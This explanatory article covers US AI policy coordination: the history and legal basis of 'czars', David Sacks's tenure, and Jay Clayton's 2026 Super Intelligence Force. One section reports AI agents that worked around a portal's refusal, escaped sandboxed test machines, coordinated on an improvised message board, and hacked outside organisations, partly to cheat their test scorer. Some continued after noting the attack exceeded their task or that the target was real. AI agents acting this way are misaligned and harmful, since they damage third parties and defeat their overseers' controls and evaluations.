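# AI Czars, Superintelligence as a National Security Issue, and the Dispute over Pace

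## The events of 2026 and the offices involved

An AI czar is an official whom a president or prime minister puts in charge of coordinating artificial intelligence policy across the government. The title is informal and not defined in any US statute. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump gave the title to Jay Clayton, who was already Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the Senate-confirmed head of the US intelligence community. Trump also put him in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official name for all artificial intelligence.

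In a television interview in September, before he was named AI czar, Clayton called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development, arguing that other countries were continuing theirs, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. By then, AI systems had broken into the computers of several outside organisations, and the heads of two leading companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had asked for a slower pace.

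### The year in order

- Before the summer: David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and the first person to hold the czar title, left the role. His stint as a special government employee, a temporary status, had run out, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains, and he went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).
- July: The Senate confirmed Clayton as DNI. He is a former Wall Street lawyer, securities regulator and federal prosecutor with no background in the tech industry, as The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* notes.
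- July to September: OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government disclosed a run of break-ins by AI systems, some of them months old.
- September: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, called for slower development. Late in the month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI safety, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
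- 29 September: Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of internal checks and outside reviews. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- 4 October: Trump announced the SIF and named Clayton to lead it.
- Mid-October: The SIF held its first meeting and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), and it told the companies to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).
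- 3 November: The Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, days after Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
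- 3 December: Members of the SIF met the companies behind the Accord and set the first dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

Elon Musk signed the Accord for his AI company xAI, but the White House's December list includes SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

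### The incidents, and who established them

All of the break-ins involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and code. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending worked around a refusal on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and ran on virtual computers that should have had no internet access. Agents escaped, and from 10 July they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported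 on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in runs going back to April.

The Hugging Face case is the best documented because outsiders investigated it. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and many had been stuck on impossible tasks. Some noted in their written reasoning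 that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead anyway.

The inquiry was independent but had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The inquiry did not cover the earlier episodes in training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself.

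The only account of those parts is OpenAI's own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It dates the first message on such a board to 12 May and says that one of the company's teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the board was. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

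Anthropic's three cases look different, at least by the company's own account. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a misconfigured test. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, and it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. That view is partly fair, but it fits one of the cases badly. In four runs against the same company, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. A newer research model did stop in a separate case. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into so few runs, and in July it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

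In Australia, OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion did more political damage than the intrusion itself. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, almost three months after the event, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the wait, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but still opened a forensic investigation.

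### How capable the models are

These investigations also give a rough measure of frontier models' current hacking ability. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, has 898 tasks, in each of which a model must break into a piece of software through a given flaw. OpenAI found that, before the incident, its models had solved 700 of these tasks at least once and had never solved the other 198. Some of the 198 are probably impossible, since Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks cannot be solved as set. For comparison, Anthropic used a set of 40 challenges when it began this kind of testing in February 2025.

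One success is little evidence of reliability, and a model that is good at breaking software may be mediocre at much else. But the July agents went beyond any exercise. They found several flaws unknown to the software's makers, chained them together, and gained administrator-level control of systems at two companies. One of Anthropic's models put a malicious software package on a public registry, and within about an hour it had run on 15 real systems. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable ability soon. By December the discussion had extended to cryptography. The SIF and the companies felt the need to repeat the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CNA quotes the White House.

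### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has the force of law only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power he is using. The renaming order of 29 September is an easy case because Trump can tell civil servants which words to use, though El Cronista notes that the order applies only where the law allows. It does not require companies or newspapers to use the same words.

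An executive order can bind a private firm only if a statute gives the president that power. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. A president can revoke an order as quickly as issue one, and Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president also cannot appropriate money by order, and the courts can strike an order down, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when Harry Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills.

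A statute would last longer, but Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, and the November elections do not make one likely soon. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), using race calls by the Associated Press (AP), reports that Democrats won the House and flipped seven Senate seats. The AP's own coverage, in Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026), reports the same result. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could conceivably attach an AI provision to one of the twelve annual spending bills, which need votes from both parties to pass.

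The Democrats do gain the power to investigate. Committees in both chambers will be able to demand documents and call officials and company executives to testify. Democrats also gain a say over appointments. This does not affect Clayton, whom the Senate has already confirmed as DNI and who needs no vote to be czar, but a successor as DNI would need some Democratic support.

### Who does what in Washington

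Several federal offices had a stake in AI before the SIF existed. The seven below come up most often.

| Office | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Head of the intelligence community | Advises the president on intelligence, sets priorities for 18 agencies and offices, and draws up their main joint budget |
| National Security Council (NSC) | White House | Brings the president and senior cabinet members together on security policy; the national security adviser runs its staff |
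| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | White House | Advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal research |
| National Cyber Director | White House | Advises the president on cybersecurity and leads work on the national cyber strategy |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and classified networks |
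| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps defend civilian federal networks and assists operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Tests AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with their developers, and works on standards |

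To see how the offices divide the work, suppose that another company's AI agents broke into a US power utility next month. CISA would offer the utility help, the NSA would look for foreign involvement, and CAISI could test the model if the developer allowed it. The National Cyber Director would try to coordinate the agencies, and the DNI would tell the president what the intelligence showed. The NSC would meet if the matter was serious enough. The FBI, which is not in the table, would investigate any crime. None of the seven has a general power to order the developer to stop training the model.

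Clayton's office is an odd fit for some of this work. Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, largely to make intelligence agencies share information. The office was not meant to regulate American companies and has no laboratory for testing their products. According to KUNR, the three other officials Trump named to the SIF in his announcement run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering branch. None of them runs any of the other six offices in the table.

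So it is unclear who leads on AI in Washington, or what Clayton can make the rest of the government do. It is also unsettled whether he should treat AI as a national security issue, which calls for different tools and much more secrecy than a matter of science or consumer protection. A third question is how fast AI development should go, which he and the heads of two leading AI companies disagreed about in September.

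## What a policy czar is and where the power comes from

Newspapers, and sometimes presidents, use the nickname "czar" for an official who coordinates one policy across agencies that he or she does not run. The title has no legal force, so any legal power the official has comes from another source, such as a statute, an executive order or a second post. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) notes that some people use the word as shorthand for a long title and others use it to complain that the White House is gathering power. Reporters have also used it for Senate-confirmed officials, including a deputy interior secretary who became the "water czar". Lists of czars differ depending on whom the compiler counts.

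The nickname "czar" goes back at least to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. A 1942 newspaper cartoon shows his czars for prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar will sit. Richard Nixon had an energy czar in 1973, and Bill Clinton had one for Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived.

### How a czar differs from other officials

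A department head has a staff and budget and uses powers that Congress wrote into law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter when the administration put export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A czar could have argued for that letter, but his signature would have had no legal effect.

Statutory coordinators, such as the National Cyber Director, do the same work as a czar, but Congress created their offices and only Congress can abolish them. An ordinary adviser gives the president opinions and has no duty to coordinate anyone. A commission, often drawn partly from outside government, studies a question and writes a report that agencies are free to ignore. PCAST, the science council that David Sacks now co-chairs, is a standing body of this kind.

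These boundaries are loose in practice. An adviser whom the president trusts may end up coordinating much of the government, and a czar is left with only an advisory role once the president stops paying attention.

### Where the power comes from

Most czars get their power mainly from access to the president. In 1937 the Brownlow Commission, which Roosevelt had set up to study how the executive branch was managed, proposed giving the president a few assistants who could not make decisions or issue instructions themselves. Roosevelt's order creating the posts also denied them authority over anyone in a department. White House aides are still in roughly the same legal position. Agencies cooperate anyway, because an aide who talks to the president every morning may well be passing on his wishes. An aide who loses that access loses this power too.

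A czar can also call meetings. Someone has to bring ten agencies into a room, choose the agenda and explain their disagreements to the president in a memo. Whoever writes that memo has a lot of say over which options look reasonable. An agency that dislikes the result can still go to its own cabinet secretary, who may have better access to the president than the czar does.

Another source of power is the review of documents before they are issued. Before a president signs an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's own staff, normally sends the draft to the affected agencies, and the Justice Department checks that it is legal. OMB also clears agencies' testimony and draft bills, and one of its offices reviews major regulations. A czar with a role in this process can object to a document, rewrite it or delay it. This is mostly a power to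 delay, since the czar still needs somebody else to issue the document.

Budgets are harder for a czar to influence. Agencies send OMB their budget requests in the autumn, OMB sends back its decisions around the end of November, and the president's budget usually goes to Congress early the next year. Most czars can only lobby OMB during those months, but a few have a legal right to review the requests. Congress can disregard the president's budget when it appropriates the money.

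A czar's most solid source of power is legal authority already held through another job. Jay Clayton, for example, is also Director of National Intelligence. But Congress gives each office its powers for particular purposes, and being named czar does not expand them.

### Forms of appointment

The way a czar enters government determines how much he must disclose, who else may pay him, and whether Congress can expect him to answer questions.

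| | Senate-confirmed officer | Full-time White House aide | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | President and Senate | President | President or an agency |
| Time limit | Usually none | None | No more than 130 days in any 365 |
| Outside earnings | Barred for full-time presidential appointees | Barred for full-time presidential appointees | Allowed, within conflict-of-interest law |
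| Financial disclosure | Public, with a copy to the Senate committee before the vote | Public for senior staff | Public or confidential, depending on pay and days worked |
| Testimony to Congress | Routine | Rare, and presidents often resist it | Depends on the post; a White House adviser is treated like other aides |

Congress created the special category so that the government could use outside experts without making them give up their careers. The criminal conflict-of-interest law still applies to them. It forbids officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver or an exemption. The official who appointed them decides whether to grant an individual waiver, normally after consulting the Office of Government Ethics (OGE).

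The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Advisers' Testimony Before Congressional Committees* explains that presidents have sometimes resisted letting their aides testify because questions could expose the advice those aides gave them, while Congress has a constitutional right to the information it needs for its work. Presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot compel their closest advisers to appear. Federal trial judges rejected that claim in 2008 and 2019, but the Supreme Court has never settled it.

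### Drugs, Ebola and cybersecurity

The drug czar fits the nickname better than the strict definition. Congress passed a bill to create such an office in 1982, but Ronald Reagan vetoed it, partly because he expected another layer of bureaucracy to cause friction. A 1988 law created the Office of National Drug Control Policy, whose director the Senate confirms. Agencies must submit their drug budgets to the director, who has the unusually strong statutory power to certify whether they are adequate. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget and asked for another $141 million, but he had to bargain with the department and got only part of it.

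Ron Klain, the Ebola coordinator, had no such statute. Barack Obama appointed him in October 2014, after a man who had travelled from Liberia died of the disease in Dallas and two of his nurses caught it. Klain was a lawyer and political manager, and Republicans in Congress complained that he had no medical background. But the health agencies already had doctors working on Ebola. The government lacked one person to keep those agencies, the Pentagon and the aid agency working to the same plan. Klain reported to the president's national security and homeland security advisers. Congress provided roughly $5.4 billion in emergency money during his four months or so in the job.

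It is hard to say how much Klain contributed to the outcome, because the agencies had begun their response before he arrived. Still, his job suited a temporary coordinator because the goal was clear, most of the legal powers already existed, and there was an obvious point at which he could leave.

Cybersecurity has no end point, but the White House post for coordinating it could be abolished without a vote in Congress. Obama named a cyber coordinator in December 2009, and John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, abolished the post in May 2018 as an unnecessary layer. Congress responded with a law in January 2021 that created a National Cyber Director with Senate confirmation, a staff and the right to review agencies' cyber budgets. Because that office is established by law, a national security adviser cannot abolish it.

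The law could not guarantee the director influence, though. Axios reported in June 2026 that the current director, Sean Cairncross, had clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response to powerful AI models. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but Trump listened to him, and banks and infrastructure operators trusted him.

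### The dispute over accountability

The main objection to czars is that they let a president give one person great influence over policy without the Senate's consent and with little oversight afterwards. The legal objection rests on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which requires Senate approval for "Officers of the United States" but allows Congress to waive it for lesser ones. The Supreme Court reads "officer" to mean somebody who exercises significant authority under federal law, which excludes an aide who only advises. A czar without Senate confirmation is therefore constitutional so long as he has no real legal powers, but he still has great influence if the whole government does as he asks.

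In 1971, Senator Ernest Hollings complained that to learn the policy on textiles he had to visit a White House aide instead of the commerce secretary, and that the secretary had to do the same. The complaint returned in 2009 after Obama created several coordinating posts. Senator Russ Feingold, a Democrat, held a hearing on czars, and the administration refused to send a witness, which Feingold called ironic. The Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge* recounts that the administration instead sent a three-page letter from the White House counsel denying that the posts raised any problem of accountability.

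Defenders of czars answer that presidents need them because many problems cross departmental lines and one cabinet secretary cannot easily give orders to another. Halstead (2009), in *Examining the History and Legality of Executive Branch 'Czars'*, told Feingold's subcommittee that presidents had long relied on advisers. Relyea (2009), in *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent*, traced policy czars back to the Second World War. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee argued that the Constitution lets a president seek advice as he thinks best, and added that Congress has exempted close advisers from some record-keeping rules. On this view, a White House aide is like a member of a senator's staff, who does not need the president's approval.

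This reply works well for advice, but less well when departments treat the adviser's view as the decision, because the official who signs the document then answers to Congress for somebody else's choice. Congress can also cut off the money. Spending laws passed in December 2011 and January 2014 barred funding for four of Obama's posts, covering health reform, climate, the car industry and urban affairs. By then most of the original holders had moved on, and the administration maintained that the president could take advice from whomever he liked.

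Critics also doubt that czars achieve much. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service writes that they generally fail to solve the problems they are given, blur lines of authority and demoralise the officials who had the job before. Another thinks they sometimes succeed but irritate the cabinet. It is hard to tell from the historical record which scholar is right, because presidents tend to appoint czars for problems that are already going badly, so we would expect poor results on average even if czars helped.

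### AI coordination under Biden

Before anyone held the title of AI czar, Congress created a small AI office through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The office sat inside OSTP, the White House science office, and coordinated federal research. It had no power over companies, and Joe Biden ran his wider AI policy through the White House.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a White House AI Council of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, led by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. The Council divided the work among agencies and pressed them to finish it. Ben Buchanan, an academic who had already worked on technology in the White House, was special adviser for AI. He supplied expertise and dealt with companies and foreign governments. Neither Reed nor Buchanan was an AI czar in the sense that Sacks later was.

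That design made sense for this order, which AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* classifies as applying mainly to the government itself. The order gave agencies long lists of tasks with deadlines. After a year, the White House announced that they had finished all of the more than one hundred actions due by then. This was the administration's own count, and a guideline finished on time may not be followed. But agencies often miss such deadlines, so the Council probably made some difference.

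The Council ended when Trump revoked the order that gave it its legal basis. The testing centre that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden survived, renamed CAISI, because it was part of an agency with its own staff and budget.

### David Sacks in office

Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would be his "AI and crypto czar", a position Fortune (2024) described as newly created. Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. While he worked for the White House as a special government employee, he remained a general partner of Craft Ventures, his venture capital firm.

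In a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress asked Sacks in September 2025 how many days he had worked toward the 130-day limit. Ethics rules count any day on which such an employee is paid or does more than trivial work, and the members also asked whether he had answered official emails while in California. They calculated that he would have reached 130 days on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration. Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. That was possible, since 130 days a year is two and a half days a week, but outsiders could not check because the White House had published no count of his days.

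His investments drew more criticism. The White House gave him waivers to work on policies affecting companies in which he had a stake. He first sold some holdings. He and his firm sold around $200 million in crypto-related assets, and a June 2025 White House memo listed xAI and Meta among the AI investments he was selling, according to Axios (2025). In December 2025, NPR reported in a story carried by The Public's Radio that documents still showed him and Craft Ventures with more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

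Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. The job may well have cost him a lot, because selling early stakes in successful companies is expensive. But he overstated OGE's role, since the law leaves the decision on a waiver to the appointing official. In May 2025 Elizabeth Warren had already asked OGE to account for the crypto waiver, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Almost any young software company had some tie to AI by 2025, so the figure of 400 includes many firms that had little at stake in a particular White House decision. But Sacks favoured fast adoption and light rules across the industry, and a broad portfolio of technology companies would gain from both.

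None of this proves that he gave advice for his own profit. He held similar views before he took the job, as did many people without his investments. But a Senate confirmation would have made his holdings public at the start, and a committee could have demanded that he sell more of them.

### What can be traced to Sacks

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump's first major AI order of the term, shows the czar's formal role. The order, Executive Order 14179, told Sacks to write an AI action plan within 180 days with the president's science adviser and the national security adviser. The same officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify what conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. They could not cancel any of it themselves. The order left that to the agency heads, within the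 law, and stated that it did not affect any agency's legal authority.

The order let the science adviser and the national security adviser, but not Sacks, decide which other agencies to involve in the action plan. This suggests that Sacks was slightly junior to his co-authors.

The 23-page AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended actions across the government, from faster permits for data centres to testing frontier models for national security risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits it to Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. Dean Ball, then a policy adviser at OSTP, did much of the drafting and was the plan's "organizing author", according to Statecraft, a newsletter that interviews former officials. Ball told Lawfare that OSTP had brought him in largely to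 lead the drafting, and that putting the plan into effect would take different skills, which he did not have. He left the government soon after the plan was published.

The plan is therefore only partly the product of the czar's office. It matches the opinions of Kratsios and Trump as well as those of Sacks, and there is no public record of which passages Sacks wrote, changed or blocked. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing on the plan in January 2026. It listed Kratsios, whom the Senate had confirmed, as its witness and asked how OSTP was coordinating the agencies. Congress evidently regarded Kratsios as the person answerable for the plan.

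Sacks left a clearer mark on the December 2025 order against state AI laws. NPR called him its architect and reported that the idea had got nowhere the first few times he pushed for it. The order's text supports that description. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, requires the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consult him on different parts of the work. A new team of Justice Department lawyers must consult him on which state laws to challenge, and agencies must consult him before attaching conditions to their grants. The order also directs Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law that would override the states. Trump unveiled a legislative framework in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence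 Innovation and Security* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it, so the lasting change Sacks sought still depends on a vote there.

His record on chips is more mixed. *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (Mintz, 2025) reported that in September 2025 he was urging senators to remove new limits on chip sales from the annual defence bill. Congress did leave them out of the final law, but Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lobbied for the same result and would probably have done so without a czar. Sacks also defended the administration's decision to scrap Biden's "diffusion rule", which had capped chip exports to much of the world, and complained in remarks quoted by Mintz that the rule had made diffusion "a bad word". His public defence is poor evidence that he caused the decision, which the Commerce Department had the legal power to make.

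Sacks stepped down in late March 2026. The administration cited the 130-day limit, and *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had not served the days consecutively. The limit probably doesn't fully explain his departure, because it applies to any period of 365 days, and Trump could have brought him back once enough of the older days had dropped out of the count. Instead, Sacks became co-chair of PCAST alongside Kratsios, with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the members. The council advises the president and runs no agency.

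His best-documented intervention came two months later. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks attended briefings that week and indicated he would not oppose the order. He then called Trump on the day of the planned signing to object. He feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump postponed the order when some of the invited executives were already on their way to the ceremony.

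Sacks's own contribution is uncertain. Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also lobbied Trump, and Semafor, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, credits the three men jointly, with help from sympathetic staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, an argument he had often made before. He signed an order on advanced AI in June, so the campaign only delayed federal action. But Sacks, a former czar with no power over the order, had helped hold up weeks of work by several departments, apparently with a phone call.

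The czar title stayed vacant until October. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped AI policy with Sacks, was also leaving. In June, Axios found that influence was spread among Lutnick, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council aide who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan. Of these four, only Lutnick and Bessent ran departments with their own legal powers.

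## The Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton

The Super Intelligence Force works under a charter that the White House had not released when the press began reporting on it in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported details, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed to POLITICO that its copy was genuine. POLITICO's account is the fullest, and it is available in Croatian in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

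### What the charter asks for

The SIF has to recommend how the government and private companies could better prepare for AI-related threats to the country, and write a report on the risks of AI. N1 lists the report's main topics as cybersecurity, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties, and the consequences of regulating too much. The list doesn't include the consequences of regulating too little, although the rest of the report could cover them.

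The charter covers banking, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services, and singles out biological threats and the water supply, both of which had worried officials for months. In August the administration started a programme to protect vulnerable water utilities after a series of cyberattacks on local systems. Anthropic had disclosed several cases in which scientists abroad used its models to research dangerous pathogens.

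The SIF's most concrete task is to review how AI companies tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety limits), and to propose ways of improving the government's response. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, reports that the SIF is to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authorities. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* and UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* report that it may consider legally requiring companies to notify the government. These accounts are compatible if the charter mentions such a requirement without endorsing it.

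A voluntary reporting system relies on the company with the most reason to keep quiet. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. A legal duty would have to define an incident, name an agency to receive the report and set a deadline. California already gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A deadline that runs from the intrusion can pass before anyone at the company notices the problem, but one that runs from discovery gives more time to a company that monitors its agents badly.

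Under the charter, the companies are ultimately responsible for the risks their models create, and the government's role is to understand what is happening and enforce the law. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the SIF would rely mainly on industry to manage risk. A body with these instructions is unlikely to become a regulator.

### The first meeting and the deadline

At its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October, the SIF agreed to ask PCAST, the president's science council, for a study of AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report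 On Technology's Risks*.

Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks will lead this study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The choice is awkward because Sacks lobbied against the order on voluntary model testing in May, and one of the council's members, Mark Zuckerberg, runs a company whose models the study ought to cover. But the council falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that normally makes outside advisers meet in public, so the public may see more of this study than of the SIF's own work.

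The SIF's four leaders also warned AI companies that week that late notification, inadequate fixes and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". According to Stan, the SIF's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Without a new rule, the leaders would have to rely on existing law, or on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House, to enforce the warning.

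The SIF's 120-day term probably ends on 12 February 2027. Gold reports that the period began when the charter was adopted at the 15 October meeting, and the White House also described the group as formally established for 120 days at that meeting. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the term would end on 1 February. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the term or move the SIF's functions to another agency.

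By early December the SIF's public output was mainly announcements and accounts of meetings. The latest followed the 3 December meeting about the Accord, and Reuters reported it in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, published in The Standard.

### Who sits on it

Clayton chairs the force and has three vice chairs. The table lists their tasks, as reported by CNA, and their careers, as described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

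| Leader | Regular post | Task in the SIF | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Putting the Accord into effect, with the National Cyber Director | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); US attorney in Manhattan |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility | Solicitor general of Virginia; counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell |
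| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles are members too, as is Richard Walters, a deputy White House chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times summary. N1 also lists officials from the NSA and the health department. These lists are incomplete and do not include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the government's voluntary reviews of new models.

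The SIF reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). Wiles is a member of the group, receives its report and decides whether it continues, so she is in a stronger position than Clayton if they disagree about the findings.

Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state under George W. Bush, are outside advisers, Sacks on technology and Rice on national security. Calling them advisers rather than members helps the group stay exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which does not cover groups made up only of regular federal officials. A court could still apply the act's rules on open meetings if outsiders effectively served as members.

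The members disagree about AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Bessent and Wiles among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry more that new rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Michael is also designing the incident-reporting system. He may build a good one, since an official who dislikes licensing can still want to know about break-ins, but he is unlikely to propose one that lets the government delay a release.

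### Clayton's record

Clayton became DNI on 3 August, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so he had been in the post for two months when Trump made him czar. He has never worked in the tech industry, but he earned an engineering degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 1988 before going on to Cambridge and law school. To say he has "no technology background" is therefore slightly too strong, though a degree from 1988 is little help in judging a frontier model.

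His years at the SEC are more relevant. Soon after he took over in 2017, he disclosed that hackers had broken into the commission's filing system the year before. In 2018 the commission fined the company formerly called Yahoo $35 million for waiting about two years to tell investors about an enormous data breach. Clayton has therefore seen late notification both as the head of a hacked organisation and as a regulator. In Manhattan he ran an office that prosecutes terrorism and espionage as well as financial crime, which helped him meet the legal requirement that a DNI have extensive national security expertise.

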